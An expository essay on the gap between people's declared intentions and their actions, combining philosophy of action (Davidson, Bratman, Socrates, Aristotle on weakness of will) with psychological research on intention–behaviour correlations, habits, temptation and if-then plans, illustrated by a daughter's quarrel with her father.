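# Declared intentions, competing motives and the difficulty of stating human values

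## What it means to intend, to want and to value

People often sincerely say they will do one thing and then do another. To explain this gap, philosophers of action ask what an intention is and how desires, beliefs and judgments lead to behavior. Experimental psychologists measure the gap and look for the processes that produce it. The gap also matters to ethics because what people declare and what they do are both evidence of what they value, and the two can conflict.

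A woman in her thirties plans to spend a long weekend with her parents. Earlier visits have ended in quarrels, and on Thursday she tells her partner that this time she is going to get along with them. She means it. Friday goes well. At dinner on Saturday, her father asks whether she has thought any more about finishing her degree. She shouts that he has never taken her work seriously and leaves the table. By Sunday morning she regrets it and says, truthfully as far as she can tell, that she never wanted a fight.

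### Desires, motives, intentions, judgments and values

A desire is a state that inclines a person toward something, whether or not they approve of it. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, distinguishes desires from beliefs by what they do: a belief represents how things are, while a desire represents how they could be and moves the person to bring that about. The daughter wants a peaceful weekend and an early night. When her father asks his question, she also wants to make him stop talking.

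A desire counts as a motive only if it helps to produce an action. Her wish for an early night may contribute nothing to what happens on Saturday. Emotions and aims can be motives too, and motives in this sense are a wider class than what philosophers call motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the narrower notion with Othello, who kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so the fact that he believes it explains the killing. The dinner may have the same structure. The daughter shouts because, as she sees it, her father is belittling her. If he was only curious, the fact that she believed he was belittling her explains the shouting.

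An intention is a commitment to do something. It settles what to do and guides further planning. A declared intention is one a person sincerely states, to others or to themselves, as the daughter does on Thursday. Such statements usually sound like predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that people ordinarily express an intention by saying "I am going to do A", and that the philosopher Paul Grice found it peculiar to say "I intend to do A, but I might not do it". Some philosophers conclude that intending to act includes believing that one will; others explain the oddity differently. Either way, the partner hears both a commitment and a forecast, and the forecast can be wrong even when the commitment is real.

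Better judgment is a person's own conclusion about which available action is best, all things considered. A person can intend something without judging it best, as when the daughter decides on the five o'clock train while thinking the six o'clock just as good. A person can also intend something against their better judgment, as when a smoker concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on. On Thursday the daughter's judgment and intention agree. It is unclear whether she still judged it best to keep the peace when she shouted. If she did, and she shouted freely and intentionally, she showed weakness of will.

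Finally, a value is something a person cares about in a way that has authority for them. The daughter values her relationship with her mother in this sense, because she would count damage to it as a loss even when she did not feel like being kind. Her craving for a third glass of wine inclines her toward the bottle but lacks that authority. Philosophers disagree about where a value's authority comes from.

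### Belief and desire as causes of action

The standard account of how these states produce action goes back to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Many philosophers then held that giving someone's reasons for an action could not be a way of giving its causes, and Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes the paper as a reaction against that doctrine. Its positive view has two parts, which Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out. A reason for acting consists of a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. And the pair causes the action. In a formula, a person does A intentionally only if, for some feature F:

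- the person has a favorable attitude toward actions that are F,
- the person believes that doing A is F, and
- this attitude and this belief cause the person to do A.

On Friday the daughter asks about her father's garden because she wants to keep the conversation friendly and believes the garden is a friendly subject.

The account also distinguishes what people do intentionally from what they merely bring about. In Davidson's best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) retells, someone flips a switch, lights up a room and alerts a burglar. For Davidson this is one act under several descriptions. It is intentional as flipping the switch and lighting the room, because the person wanted light, but unintentional as alerting the burglar, because the person didn't know he was there. Similarly, the daughter may raise her voice intentionally and make her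 mother cry without having considered it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson held that reasons must be causes because people sometimes have a good reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. When the daughter leaves the table, she knows that her mother could use help in the kitchen, and she also wants to get away from her father. Either reason would make leaving sensible. If only the second moved her, then the word "because" in "she left because she wanted to get away" must mean more than that the reason fits the act, and Davidson saw no good candidate for the extra element except causation. This is a problem for anyone who asks people why they acted, since the daughter can offer the kitchen as her reason, and everything she says about the kitchen can be true, even if it had nothing to do with her leaving.

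The formula gives only necessary conditions, as Davidson's own example shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not do it intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause it "in the right way", and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is. Similarly, the daughter's wish to silence her father at dinner might have agitated her so much that the first words burst out before she had decided anything.

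Anger poses a different problem, because Davidson holds that someone who acts for a reason sees something to be said for the action. Critics point to people who shout at a broken appliance while knowing that shouting does no good. O'Brien mentions someone who scratches the eyes out of a rival's photograph with no purpose in mind. Defenders can answer that the act at least *appears* good to the angry person in the moment, even if they do not believe that it is. That is plausible for the daughter, who may have felt that shouting would finally make her father listen. But the answer weakens the connection between what moves people and what they think is worth doing, and the daughter's case depends on that connection.

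### Why intention is a separate state

Davidson's early account did little to explain the daughter's intention on Thursday, when she had formed it but not yet acted. He had assumed that once he explained acting with an intention, intending to act would be easy to explain. He later wrote that he had been wrong and that intending was the hardest of the notions to understand. A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet for the intention to be a feature of. By 1978 Davidson accepted intending as a state in its own right and identified it with an unconditional judgment that the action is desirable.

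The philosopher Michael Bratman thought that this still left out what intentions are for. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he calls people "planning creatures". In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gives two reasons why people plan instead of making each decision when it comes up. Deliberation takes time and effort, which are often short when people have to act. People also need to coordinate with one another and with themselves at later times.

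An intention serves these purposes by settling one question and raising others. Bratman's example is his own plan to fly home on Sunday. He no longer asks whether to go, but he has to work out how to reach the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, so he chooses between a cab and the bus, weighing speed and convenience against cost. The daughter's intention should work in the same way. It requires her to work out what to say if her father brings up the degree, and it rules out certain topics of conversation. If she never works out what to say, she arrives with an incomplete plan.

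Intentions also have to be consistent with one another, while desires don't. Bratman can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational. He would be irrational if he intended to do both. Similarly, the daughter can want a peaceful dinner and want to finally have things out with her father, but she can't rationally intend both for the same evening. Forming an intention commits her to one, though she still wants the other when she sits down to eat.

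The third feature is stability. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, open to revision as soon as the person's view of the situation changes. Bratman objects that reopening a decision has drawbacks, partly because other plans depend on that decision. People usually do not deliberate about whether to reconsider; they follow habit. So it can be reasonable for someone to carry out an intention even if they would, just as reasonably, have abandoned it after thinking again. For example, someone who reaches the theater and finds the tickets more expensive than expected may reasonably buy them without reconsidering.

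Bratman limits this by saying that people should reconsider a plan when it is obvious to them that dropping it would be better, even counting the time and effort of rethinking, unless they have special reason to distrust their own judgment. The daughter at the dinner table seems to fit this exception. At the height of the quarrel it may seem obvious to her that the peace is no longer worth keeping, but her memory of earlier visits gives her good reason to distrust that impression.

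Bratman's theory is disputed. He denies that an intention is an additional reason for doing what one intends, since making a foolish decision could then be enough to justify carrying it out. Critics answer that he is left recommending a habit that is beneficial in general while admitting that particular acts done from it may be irrational. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, denies that intention is a separate state and argues that pairs of desires and beliefs can play the same role. For the visit, it matters little who is right about what intentions ultimately are. Bratman's description of what they do is useful on either view, and so is his modest claim that they *normally* control conduct when the time comes.

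One of Bratman's arguments bears on the daughter's apology. A man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target through skill, he has hit it intentionally. But if he had *intended* to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, and it would be irrational to have two intentions he knew could not both succeed. Since his strategy was sensible, Bratman concludes that someone can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. The daughter may likewise have shouted intentionally while intending only to make her father stop. "I never meant to fight" could then be true of what she planned, even though it is a poor description of what she did.

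### Unnoticed, misdescribed and disowned motives

A hidden motive helps produce an action even though the person does not notice it, misdescribes it or will not admit it. Inattention is the simplest of these three cases. Someone can unwrap a candy while thinking about something else, and the movement still has a goal. Similarly, the daughter might mention her promotion three times on Friday without noticing that she wants her father to praise it.

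A person who misdescribes a motive knows that something moved them but gives the wrong account of it. The daughter says she was tired, when in fact the question hurt her. Davidson thought that people usually know their reasons without evidence, and that evidence rarely proves them wrong. Speaks observes that this is hard to reconcile with the causal theory, because it is unclear how anyone could know what caused what without observation. Davidson replied only that nobody had shown the two views to be incompatible. Experiments are needed to establish how rare such mistakes are.

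People disown a motive when they know they have it but refuse to admit it. Perhaps the daughter wanted to hurt her father, knows it, and tells her partner that she merely lost her temper. Disowning a desire is different from being alienated from it, which means not identifying with it. People sometimes freely confess to impulses they hate, and they sometimes publicly deny a motive they privately endorse. A second conversation, in confidence, may bring out a disowned motive. It probably won't correct a misdescribed one, because in that case the daughter has already answered honestly.

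### Six explanations of the outburst

The events of Saturday evening fit at least six explanations, and the answer to what the daughter values changes with the explanation.

| Explanation | What happened at dinner | What it suggests about her values |
|---|---|---|
| A lapse in carrying out the plan | She still intended to keep the peace but had no reply ready for that question. | She values getting along. The outburst reveals poor preparation. |
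| A judgment overridden | She thought that she should stop, and went on shouting. | She values getting along, if her judgment is a better guide than her conduct. |
| A preference that reversed | She preferred peace from a distance, and preferred answering back once the chance was in front of her. | The answer depends on which moment counts. |
| A state that changed what she wanted | Anger gave her a wish to wound that she had neither before nor after. | She values getting along, unless the anger drew on something she cares about when calm. |
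| An unrecognized motive | She had long wanted her father to admit that he had slighted her, and did not know it. | Her declaration left out something that moves her, which may or may not be a value. |
| A second value in conflict with the first | She cares about being treated as an adult, and at that moment peace required giving it up. | She values both, and the declaration named only one. |

Some of these explanations can be true together. Anger may have changed what she wanted and also let her act on an old motive she hadn't recognized. But they lead to different advice for the next visit. If she had a lapse, she could rehearse an answer to the question about the degree. If anger took over, she could go for a walk before dinner. If two of her values conflicted, neither remedy would solve the problem, and holding her tongue all weekend would have meant giving up something she cares about.

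## How often intentions fail and at which step

To measure how often people fail to act on their intentions, psychologists ask large numbers of people what they intend to do, wait for days or months, and then record what they did. Most of this research concerns health behavior such as exercise, diet, condom use and cancer screening, so applying it to a family visit takes some extrapolation.

### How well intentions predict behavior

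Researchers usually measure how well intentions predict behavior with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means that the strength of people's intentions does not help predict what they do, while 1 means that it predicts their behavior exactly. Psychologists conventionally treat .10 as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined six meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), covering 465 studies, and found an average correlation of .42 between intention and later behavior. Squaring the correlation shows that intention accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in behavior.

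In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran estimated the correlation between intentions and behavior at .53 across 422 studies, as Sheeran and Webb (2016) recount in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. At that level, intentions would account for 28 percent of the variation in behavior. Recent estimates are lower, closer to .42. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) found a correlation of .41 in 109 samples with 47,548 participants, reported in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*.

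Some of this correlation reflects routine. A woman who has run every morning for years intends to run tomorrow and does, but she might have run without thinking about it. Conner and Norman also report a partial correlation, which shows how well intention predicts behavior among people whose past behavior was the same. Across 239 studies it is .22, which means that intention accounts for about 5 percent of the variation that past behavior leaves unexplained. This lower figure is more relevant to the daughter, because she is trying to do something she has failed to do on earlier visits.

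Self-report probably inflates these numbers. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites an earlier review in which intention and people's sense of control over a behavior together explained 31 percent of the variation when participants reported their own behavior, but 20 percent when researchers measured it objectively. For physical activity the figures were 26 and 12 percent. Other errors make intentions look weaker than they are. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often ask whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months and then count their minutes of exercise in a single week.

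To test whether intentions cause behavior, researchers have to change people's intentions and measure what they then do, because a correlation cannot show causation. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collects 47 experiments that randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. The treatments raised intention by d = .66 and behavior by d = .36, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals differ. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75 percent of the comparison group on intention, but higher than about 64 percent on behavior.

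Conner and Norman's 2022 review reports effects of intentions on behavior of .08 to .18 in experiments and .40 to .48 in correlational studies, measured on a common scale. Random assignment accounts for some of the difference, because it removes influences that raise both intention and behavior, such as an existing routine or a nearby gym. The treatments also changed intentions only partially, whereas correlations draw on the whole range from no intention to full determination. So the smaller effects in experiments do not by themselves prove that intentions are weak causes.

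But intentions account for only part of the .36 change in behavior. In 15 further experiments, the treatments barely changed intentions (d = .07), yet behavior still changed by .20, perhaps because participants had gained skill or confidence. Subtracting these results from the main ones leaves a change of .16 in behavior for a change of .59 in intention, or about a quarter of a standard deviation of behavior per standard deviation of intention. This calculation is crude because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, but the result is close to the partial correlation of .22.

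### A hundred imaginary people

*Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports figures from Sheeran's review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47 percent of the people who intended to act did not, and 7 percent of those who did not intend to act did. The table illustrates these rates with 100 imaginary people, 70 of whom (an invented number) intend to go for a cancer screening.

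| | Went | Did not go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to go | 37 | 33 | 70 |
| Did not intend to go | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Of the 100 people, 35 did not act as they intended, and 33 of those intended to go but stayed away. Prestwich and colleagues call such people "inclined abstainers". Inclined abstainers would still outnumber the people who act without intending to if only 30 of the 100 had intended to go. The correlation between intending and going in this table is .43, so "nearly half of intenders fail" and "the correlation is .42" can describe the same situation.

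The imbalance arises because someone who doesn't intend to go for a screening can follow through by doing nothing. Someone who does intend to go has to book, remember, find the time and turn up, and any of these steps can go wrong.

The positions are reversed for intentions to refrain, because a single act breaks them. Some evidence suggests these intentions are harder to keep, since Webb and Sheeran's experiments changed health-promoting behavior more effectively than risky behavior. The daughter's intention is partly an intention to refrain. She kept the peace from Friday until dinner on Saturday, but a table with only two columns would record the weekend as a failure.

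### Where intentions fail

Sheeran and Webb divide the difficulties of carrying out an intention into getting started, staying on course and finishing. The simplest way to fail at the start is to forget. They cite a 2003 experiment by Gilles Einstein and colleagues, in which 8 percent of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24 percent forgot when they had to divide their attention.

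Outside the laboratory, the evidence on forgetting comes mostly from what people say afterward. Prestwich and colleagues cite a study of women who had intended to examine their breasts but had not, in which 70 percent said they forgot. In another study, 45 percent of people who had failed to exercise as intended said they were too busy. These answers may be honest, but it is also easier to admit to forgetting something than to not wanting to do it.

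People who remember their intention can still miss the chance to act on it, especially if the chance is brief or rare, or if they have not decided which of several possible steps to take. The daughter, for example, has perhaps two seconds between her father's question and her reply. Some intentions also require preparation. To use a condom, people must have bought one, have it at hand and raise the subject, and Sheeran and Webb note that even people with strong intentions often neglect these steps. Other people have second thoughts when the time comes, sometimes because they had not foreseen how hungry or aroused they would be.

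Competing goals can also keep people from acting on their intentions. Prestwich and colleagues describe a study in which people who had intended to use a condom did not, because having sex mattered more to them at the time than protection against HIV. Fear can have a similar effect. People who worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even when they strongly intended to go. Setting priorities seems to help. Conner and Norman's 2022 review describes a study in which people who prioritized one or two of their intended health behaviors did more of those behaviors without doing less of the others.

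Someone who has made a good start may stop checking their progress. Many people avoid looking at their bank balance or tracking what they eat, which Sheeran and Webb attribute to a wish to keep a favorable view of themselves. In 138 trials of ways to make people monitor their progress, behavior improved by an average of d = .40. People who are making good progress also sometimes ease off too early. A pleasant Friday could have made the daughter less careful on Saturday.

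Habits, which familiar cues trigger quickly and without deliberation, can help people carry out an intention or get in the way. For *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues asked 105 adults in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing. Participants had started 65 percent of these activities out of habit, and 76 percent of all the activities were in line with their intentions. At least 41 percent must have been both, so most of the habitual activities were in line with what people intended.

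Researchers disagree about whether intentions matter less once a behavior becomes habitual. Earlier reviews, including Webb and Sheeran's, found that they matter less for behavior that people repeat often in the same surroundings. But in *Effects of habit and intention on behavior*, a meta-analysis of 267 studies, Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) found that habit and intention each predicted behavior independently. Habit predicted simple, easily repeated behaviors better than it predicted others, but intention predicted them no worse. Sheeran and Webb partly reconcile these findings by suggesting that some experience with a behavior makes intentions steadier and so more predictive, and that intentions lose influence only after a lot of experience has made the behavior automatic enough.

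The snacking study *Do habits always override intentions?* fits the view that habits and intentions both affect behavior. Habitual snackers ate more snacks, people who intended to avoid snacks ate fewer, and a strong habit did not cancel the effect of the intention. But the study had only two-week totals, so it could not show whether habit or intention had the stronger effect on a given afternoon. The daughter's quarrels with her father, at the same table and over the same question, may also be partly habit, and the study suggests that her intention could still make a difference.

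### Why people act on stable intentions more often

An intention can guide an action only if the person still has it when the time comes. In seven studies described in Conner and Norman's 2022 review, the correlation between the intention to be physically active and later activity was .60 for people whose intentions stayed much the same and .27 for people whose intentions shifted. In *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022) found that people's exercise matched their intentions more closely when those intentions were stable and when they conflicted little with other goals. Stability made a significant difference in ten of the thirteen tests in their review. People whose intention to eat healthily held steady over six months were also more likely than others to be eating as they had intended six years later.

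So some inclined abstainers changed their minds rather than failing to carry out an intention. Suppose a man intends on Monday to swim on Friday, but on Wednesday decides to visit a sick friend instead. In Bratman's terms he has reconsidered, perhaps reasonably. Researchers who ask about his plans on Monday and check the pool's records on Friday will count him among the failures.

Such changes are common. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which 71 percent of the variation in daily intentions to be active came from day-to-day changes within individuals, and the rest from differences between people. They propose asking participants every day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's class, which would separate those who dropped the intention from those who still had it on Friday but did not go.

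They also warn against inferring facts about individuals from group averages. People with stronger intentions may exercise more than people with weaker ones, while each person's exercise varies with the weather or work. The daughter therefore can't learn from a correlation of .42 between people how much her own chances would improve if she resolved more firmly.

According to Sheeran and Webb, an intention is more stable when people are certain of it, expect to regret not acting, have some experience with the behavior and see it as part of who they are. People also act more reliably on intentions based on their own view of the outcome than on those formed under social pressure. So it may matter whether the daughter decided on a peaceful weekend because she wanted one or because her mother begged her to. Most of this evidence is correlational, though, and people with stable intentions may simply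 have more stable lives.

### Desires in everyday life

Questionnaires about future plans miss most of what people want during a day. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) studied these desires directly, collecting 7,827 reports from 205 adults who wore beepers for a week. The researchers divided each episode into four steps: how strong the desire was, whether it conflicted with the person's other goals, whether the person tried to resist it, and whether they acted on it. They counted a desire as conflicting if the person saw some reason not to act on it.

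People usually tried to resist desires that conflicted with a goal, but they sometimes failed. *Yielding to temptation*, an In-Mind magazine article on self-control, gives approximate numbers from this research. People experience desires during about half of their waking time, about a third of those desires conflict with other goals, and people give in to about one in six of the conflicting ones.

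The one-in-six failure rate applies to single attempts to resist a desire, while the 47 percent figure is the share of intenders who fail to act. An intention that covers a whole evening may have to survive several desires. If someone resists five times out of six and meets four temptations in one evening, the chance of resisting all four is (5/6)⁴, or about 48 percent, assuming that each attempt is independent of the others. That person would usually resist any single temptation but would still break a resolution to resist all evening about half the time.

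*What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, a second paper on the same 205 adults, reports that desires for sleep and sex were the most intense, while desires for tobacco and alcohol were on average the weakest. Hofmann and colleagues also found that personality mattered more at the early steps, in how strong a desire was and whether it caused conflict. Circumstances, such as drinking or the presence of someone already doing what the person wanted to do, mattered relatively more for whether people resisted and whether they gave in.

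People with good self-control mostly seem to have fewer of these struggles, rather than win more of them. Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, reanalyzed four later datasets with 559 participants and 32,049 reports. People who scored high on self-control reported weaker conflicts between their desires and their goals, and were more selective about indulging, tending to do so when little was at stake. Wenzel and colleagues leave open whether people do this on purpose. If they do, the daughter might do better to book a hotel room or skip the wine than to count on restraining herself at the table.

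### If-then plans

The best-studied remedy is an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. An ordinary intention has the form "I intend to do X", while an if-then plan adds an occasion and a response, as in "If Y happens, then I will do Z." For the visit, it might be "If Dad asks about my degree, then I will say I haven't decided and ask him about the garden."

Prestwich and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how such plans work. Half of the participants planned how they would collect a coupon from a nearby room, and the other half planned how they would spend it. In a seemingly unrelated word-recognition task, the first group responded faster to words that described the way to the room, such as "corridor". Eighty percent of the first group collected the coupon, compared with 50 percent of the second. The plan had made the cue easier to notice, and further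 analysis indicated that this helped to explain the difference in collection rates. Other experiments suggest that such plans also make people begin the planned response faster and with less deliberation once they notice the cue.

An early meta-analysis of 94 studies put the average benefit of planning at d = .65. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), the largest meta-analysis to date, covers 642 tests and gives average effects between .27 and .66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. The older average is near the top of that range. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, since a plan cannot make up for a weak intention.

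The benefit also varies with the behavior. Cooke (2022), in *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption*, cites an average effect of .59 for health behavior overall but .31 for drinking, and criticizes the drinking estimate for combining weekly consumption with heavy drinking sessions. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 study of Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly later reported that they had not. The successful students had planned the exercise itself in more detail, and exercising had become more automatic for them. Once the researchers accounted for these factors and the strength of the intention, planning for obstacles did not further distinguish the two groups.

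The studies of emotion are the most relevant to the daughter. *Effective regulation of affect*, by Miles, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and their coauthors, treats the gap between wanting to stay calm and getting angry as another failure to carry out a goal. This can happen because people do not notice the need to calm down, do not decide whether or how to do it, or choose a method and fail to apply it. The review presents evidence that if-then plans can help with all three problems, and the 2025 meta-analysis also found a benefit for feelings. If the daughter's plan started with her father's question, she would not have to notice her anger first. The plan would not help if he provoked her in a way she had not foreseen.

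### One failure, many possible motives

The 33 people in the table who intended to go for a screening and stayed away have the same score for intention and the same record of behavior, but their reasons could have been very different. One may have forgotten, perhaps with no other motive involved. Another may have decided that the appointment was a waste of time. Someone else may have promised to go only to please a partner and been relieved when the day had passed. And one woman may have spent the morning of the appointment at home, thinking that she ought to leave.

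The studies can therefore estimate how often people fail to do what they said they would, and which conditions make that more likely, but they cannot show which motive a person acted on in a particular case. To distinguish the woman who stayed at home from the person who had lost interest, a researcher would have to know what each of them thought best at the moment of acting, which a statement of intention from the week before does not record.

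## Acting against one's own judgment

The woman who stayed at home on the morning of her screening remembered the appointment and still thought she ought to go. If she could have gone and chose to stay, she showed weakness of will, or *akrasia*, a Greek word for lack of mastery. Many people would say that they have done the same, but philosophers have long found it hard to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of a man who chooses chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal that he thinks is healthier. His choice isn't odd, because he may think the mousse is better overall. But suppose he thinks the cereal is better *all things considered*, taste included, and freely takes the mousse anyway. It is then natural to doubt that he really thinks the cereal is better. The same doubt arises when anyone declares one thing and does another.

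### Socrates: nobody knowingly does worse

In Plato's *Protagoras*, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation, Socrates argues that weakness of will, as people usually describe it, does not happen. Most people, he says, think of knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They say that a man often knows what is best and could do it, but does something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates accepts that people have an experience they describe this way, but he thinks the description is absurd. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *The Ridiculousness of Being Overcome by Pleasure*, reads the argument as a *reductio*, which derives an absurdity from an opponent's own assumptions. It runs as follows:

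1. People call some pleasures bad only because they lead to pain later, as heavy drinking leads to disease, or because they cost greater pleasures. They call surgery and military service good, though painful, because of the pleasures and relief that follow. So by their own standards, "good" means pleasant on balance and "bad" means painful on balance.
2. If the words are interchangeable, "he does what he knows is bad because pleasure overcomes him" becomes "he does what he knows is bad because the good overcomes him", which is ridiculous.
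3. The good in question must be too small to make up for the bad, or the man would have done nothing wrong. So when pleasure overcomes him, he is accepting a larger amount of bad in exchange for a smaller amount of good.
4. The same is true if we speak only of pleasure and pain: he knowingly accepts more pain for the sake of less pleasure. It does not help to say that the pleasure comes now and the pain later, because a competent weigher allows for distance.

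Socrates then explains why anyone would make such a bad exchange. Pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are near, so the man has measured wrongly. Socrates argues that what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance, and that the remedy is an art of measurement. Plato has him conclude that nobody who knows, or even believes, that a better course is open to them will carry on with a worse one.

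Suppose answering her father back would give the daughter 3 units of satisfaction on Saturday and 8 units of misery on Sunday. At the dinner table, the 8 units of misery seem like only 2, so she answers back. According to Socrates, she did what seemed best to her at that moment, and she would have kept quiet if she had measured the misery correctly.

The argument assumes that everyone wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. If the daughter values her dignity and her mother's peace of mind as two different goods, not as amounts of pleasure, then "pleasure" and "good" are not interchangeable and step 2 fails. Socrates also assumes that people always pursue whatever they judge to be larger. But a person can know that a distant tower is taller than a nearby house while the house still looks bigger. Socrates says that the art of measurement would take away the power of such appearances. His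 opponents could reply that they had measured correctly and given in to the nearby pleasure anyway.

### Aristotle: knowledge that a person has but does not use

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view plainly contradicts the observed facts. Before desire takes hold, people who lack self-control do not think they should act as they do. But Aristotle takes seriously Socrates' idea that they act from ignorance, and asks what kind of ignorance it might be. He rejects the compromise that desire can overcome opinion but never knowledge, because some people are as convinced of their opinions as others are of what they know.

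Aristotle begins with the difference between having knowledge and using it. It would be strange for someone to act against knowledge they were using, but not against knowledge they had and were not using. This can happen in practical reasoning because it combines a general belief with beliefs about the particular case. A man may know that dry food is good for people and that food of a certain kind is dry, yet fail to bring to mind that the food in front of him is of that kind. Similarly, the daughter may know that she must not provoke her father without realizing that what she is about to say will.

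Strong emotion can cause this failure. Aristotle compares people overcome by anger or sexual desire to people who are asleep, mad or drunk, who have knowledge in one sense and lack it in another. He adds that what they say at the time doesn't prove they are using that knowledge, since a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and a beginner can string together the phrases of a subject without yet understanding it. If the daughter shouted "I know I shouldn't be saying this", Aristotle would not take her words as proof either.

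Aristotle also explains how desire and a true belief can together lead someone to act against their own judgment. A person holds a general belief that forbids tasting a sweet thing, and also believes that everything sweet is pleasant. They see that the thing in front of them is sweet and have an appetite for sweets, so they eat it. None of these beliefs is false, and only the appetite conflicts with right reason. Aristotle concludes that Socrates was partly right, because emotion overcomes the person's awareness of the particular case, not their general knowledge of what is good.

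Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of people who lack self-control. Aristotle calls people weak if they deliberate and then, because of an emotion, do not stand by their conclusion. He calls people impetuous if the emotion leads them to act before they have deliberated at all, which he thinks is typical of quick and excitable people. Forewarning helps, he says, much as people who tickle someone else first do not feel ticklish themselves: those who see an emotion coming can prepare for it. He regards impetuous people as easier to cure than weak ones, and as better, since it takes a stronger passion to defeat them. (He is also more lenient toward anger than toward appetite.)

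Weak people and impetuous people both tend to regret what they did, whereas self-indulgent people do not, because they think they ought to pursue the pleasure in front of them. For Aristotle, the daughter's regret on Sunday would be a sign that she still held her principles after Saturday evening.

Aristotle's weak person is hard to reconcile with his explanation. If the daughter deliberated at the table and concluded that she should keep quiet, she was aware of the particular case a second before she spoke. Aristotle can say that her anger then stopped her from using this knowledge. But if she still saw clearly, as she spoke, that she should not be speaking, she did what he said would be extraordinary, and his explanation seems unable to account for it.

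### Davidson's three principles

In the twentieth century, the English philosopher R. M. Hare reached a conclusion close to Socrates' without relying on pleasure. He argued that judgments about what one ought to do are meant to guide conduct, so they must answer the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me keep quiet", answers that question, and nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if they can. He concluded that when people don't do what they say they ought to do, either they could not help themselves or they don't really think they ought to do it and mean only that other people would say they ought to.

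The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described a case that seems to fit neither explanation. A dessert arrives at a college dinner with one portion for each guest, and he takes two, without snatching or losing control of himself. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. But simply denying the connection between judgment and action would also be a mistake. Bratman points out that deliberating about what is best would then be no more relevant to action than deliberating about what is chic, which matters only to people who happen to care about it.

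In his 1970 paper "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?", Davidson tried to keep the connection between judgment and action and still allow for weakness of will. He did not treat the problem as a moral one or as a matter of giving in to pleasure. In an example retold in the Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, he is lying in bed when he realizes he has not brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed and get a good night's sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

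Holton (2009), in *Akrasia*, a course handout by the philosopher Richard Holton, presents Davidson's problem as three principles. In slightly simpler words, they are:

- P1: If someone wants to do A more than B and believes they are free to do either, then whichever of the two they do intentionally will be A.
- P2: Someone who judges that A would be better than B wants to do A more than B.
- P3: People sometimes intentionally do B although they judge that A would be better and believe that they are free to do A.

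Each principle seems plausible, but they appear to contradict one another. Suppose the daughter judges keeping quiet to be better than answering back and believes she can keep quiet. By P2, she wants to keep quiet more than she wants to answer back. By P1, if she intentionally does either, she keeps quiet. So she cannot intentionally answer back, yet by P3, people sometimes do intentionally act against their own judgment.

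Davidson's solution is that "judges better" means different things in P2 and P3. Some judgments are conditional, which means they are relative to certain reasons. The daughter can think "given how much answering back would upset my mother, keeping quiet is better" and also "given how good it would feel, answering back is better" without contradicting herself. If each judgment implied that one act was simply better, she would contradict herself whenever she had reasons on both sides. So a conditional judgment does not by itself imply an unconditional one, such as "keeping quiet is better".

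The same is true when her judgment is based on every reason she considers relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to the detective Hercule Poirot, who thinks all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard. He has not yet concluded that Mustard is guilty and may want more evidence first. Similarly, the daughter can judge that keeping quiet is better *given all her reasons* without concluding that it is better.

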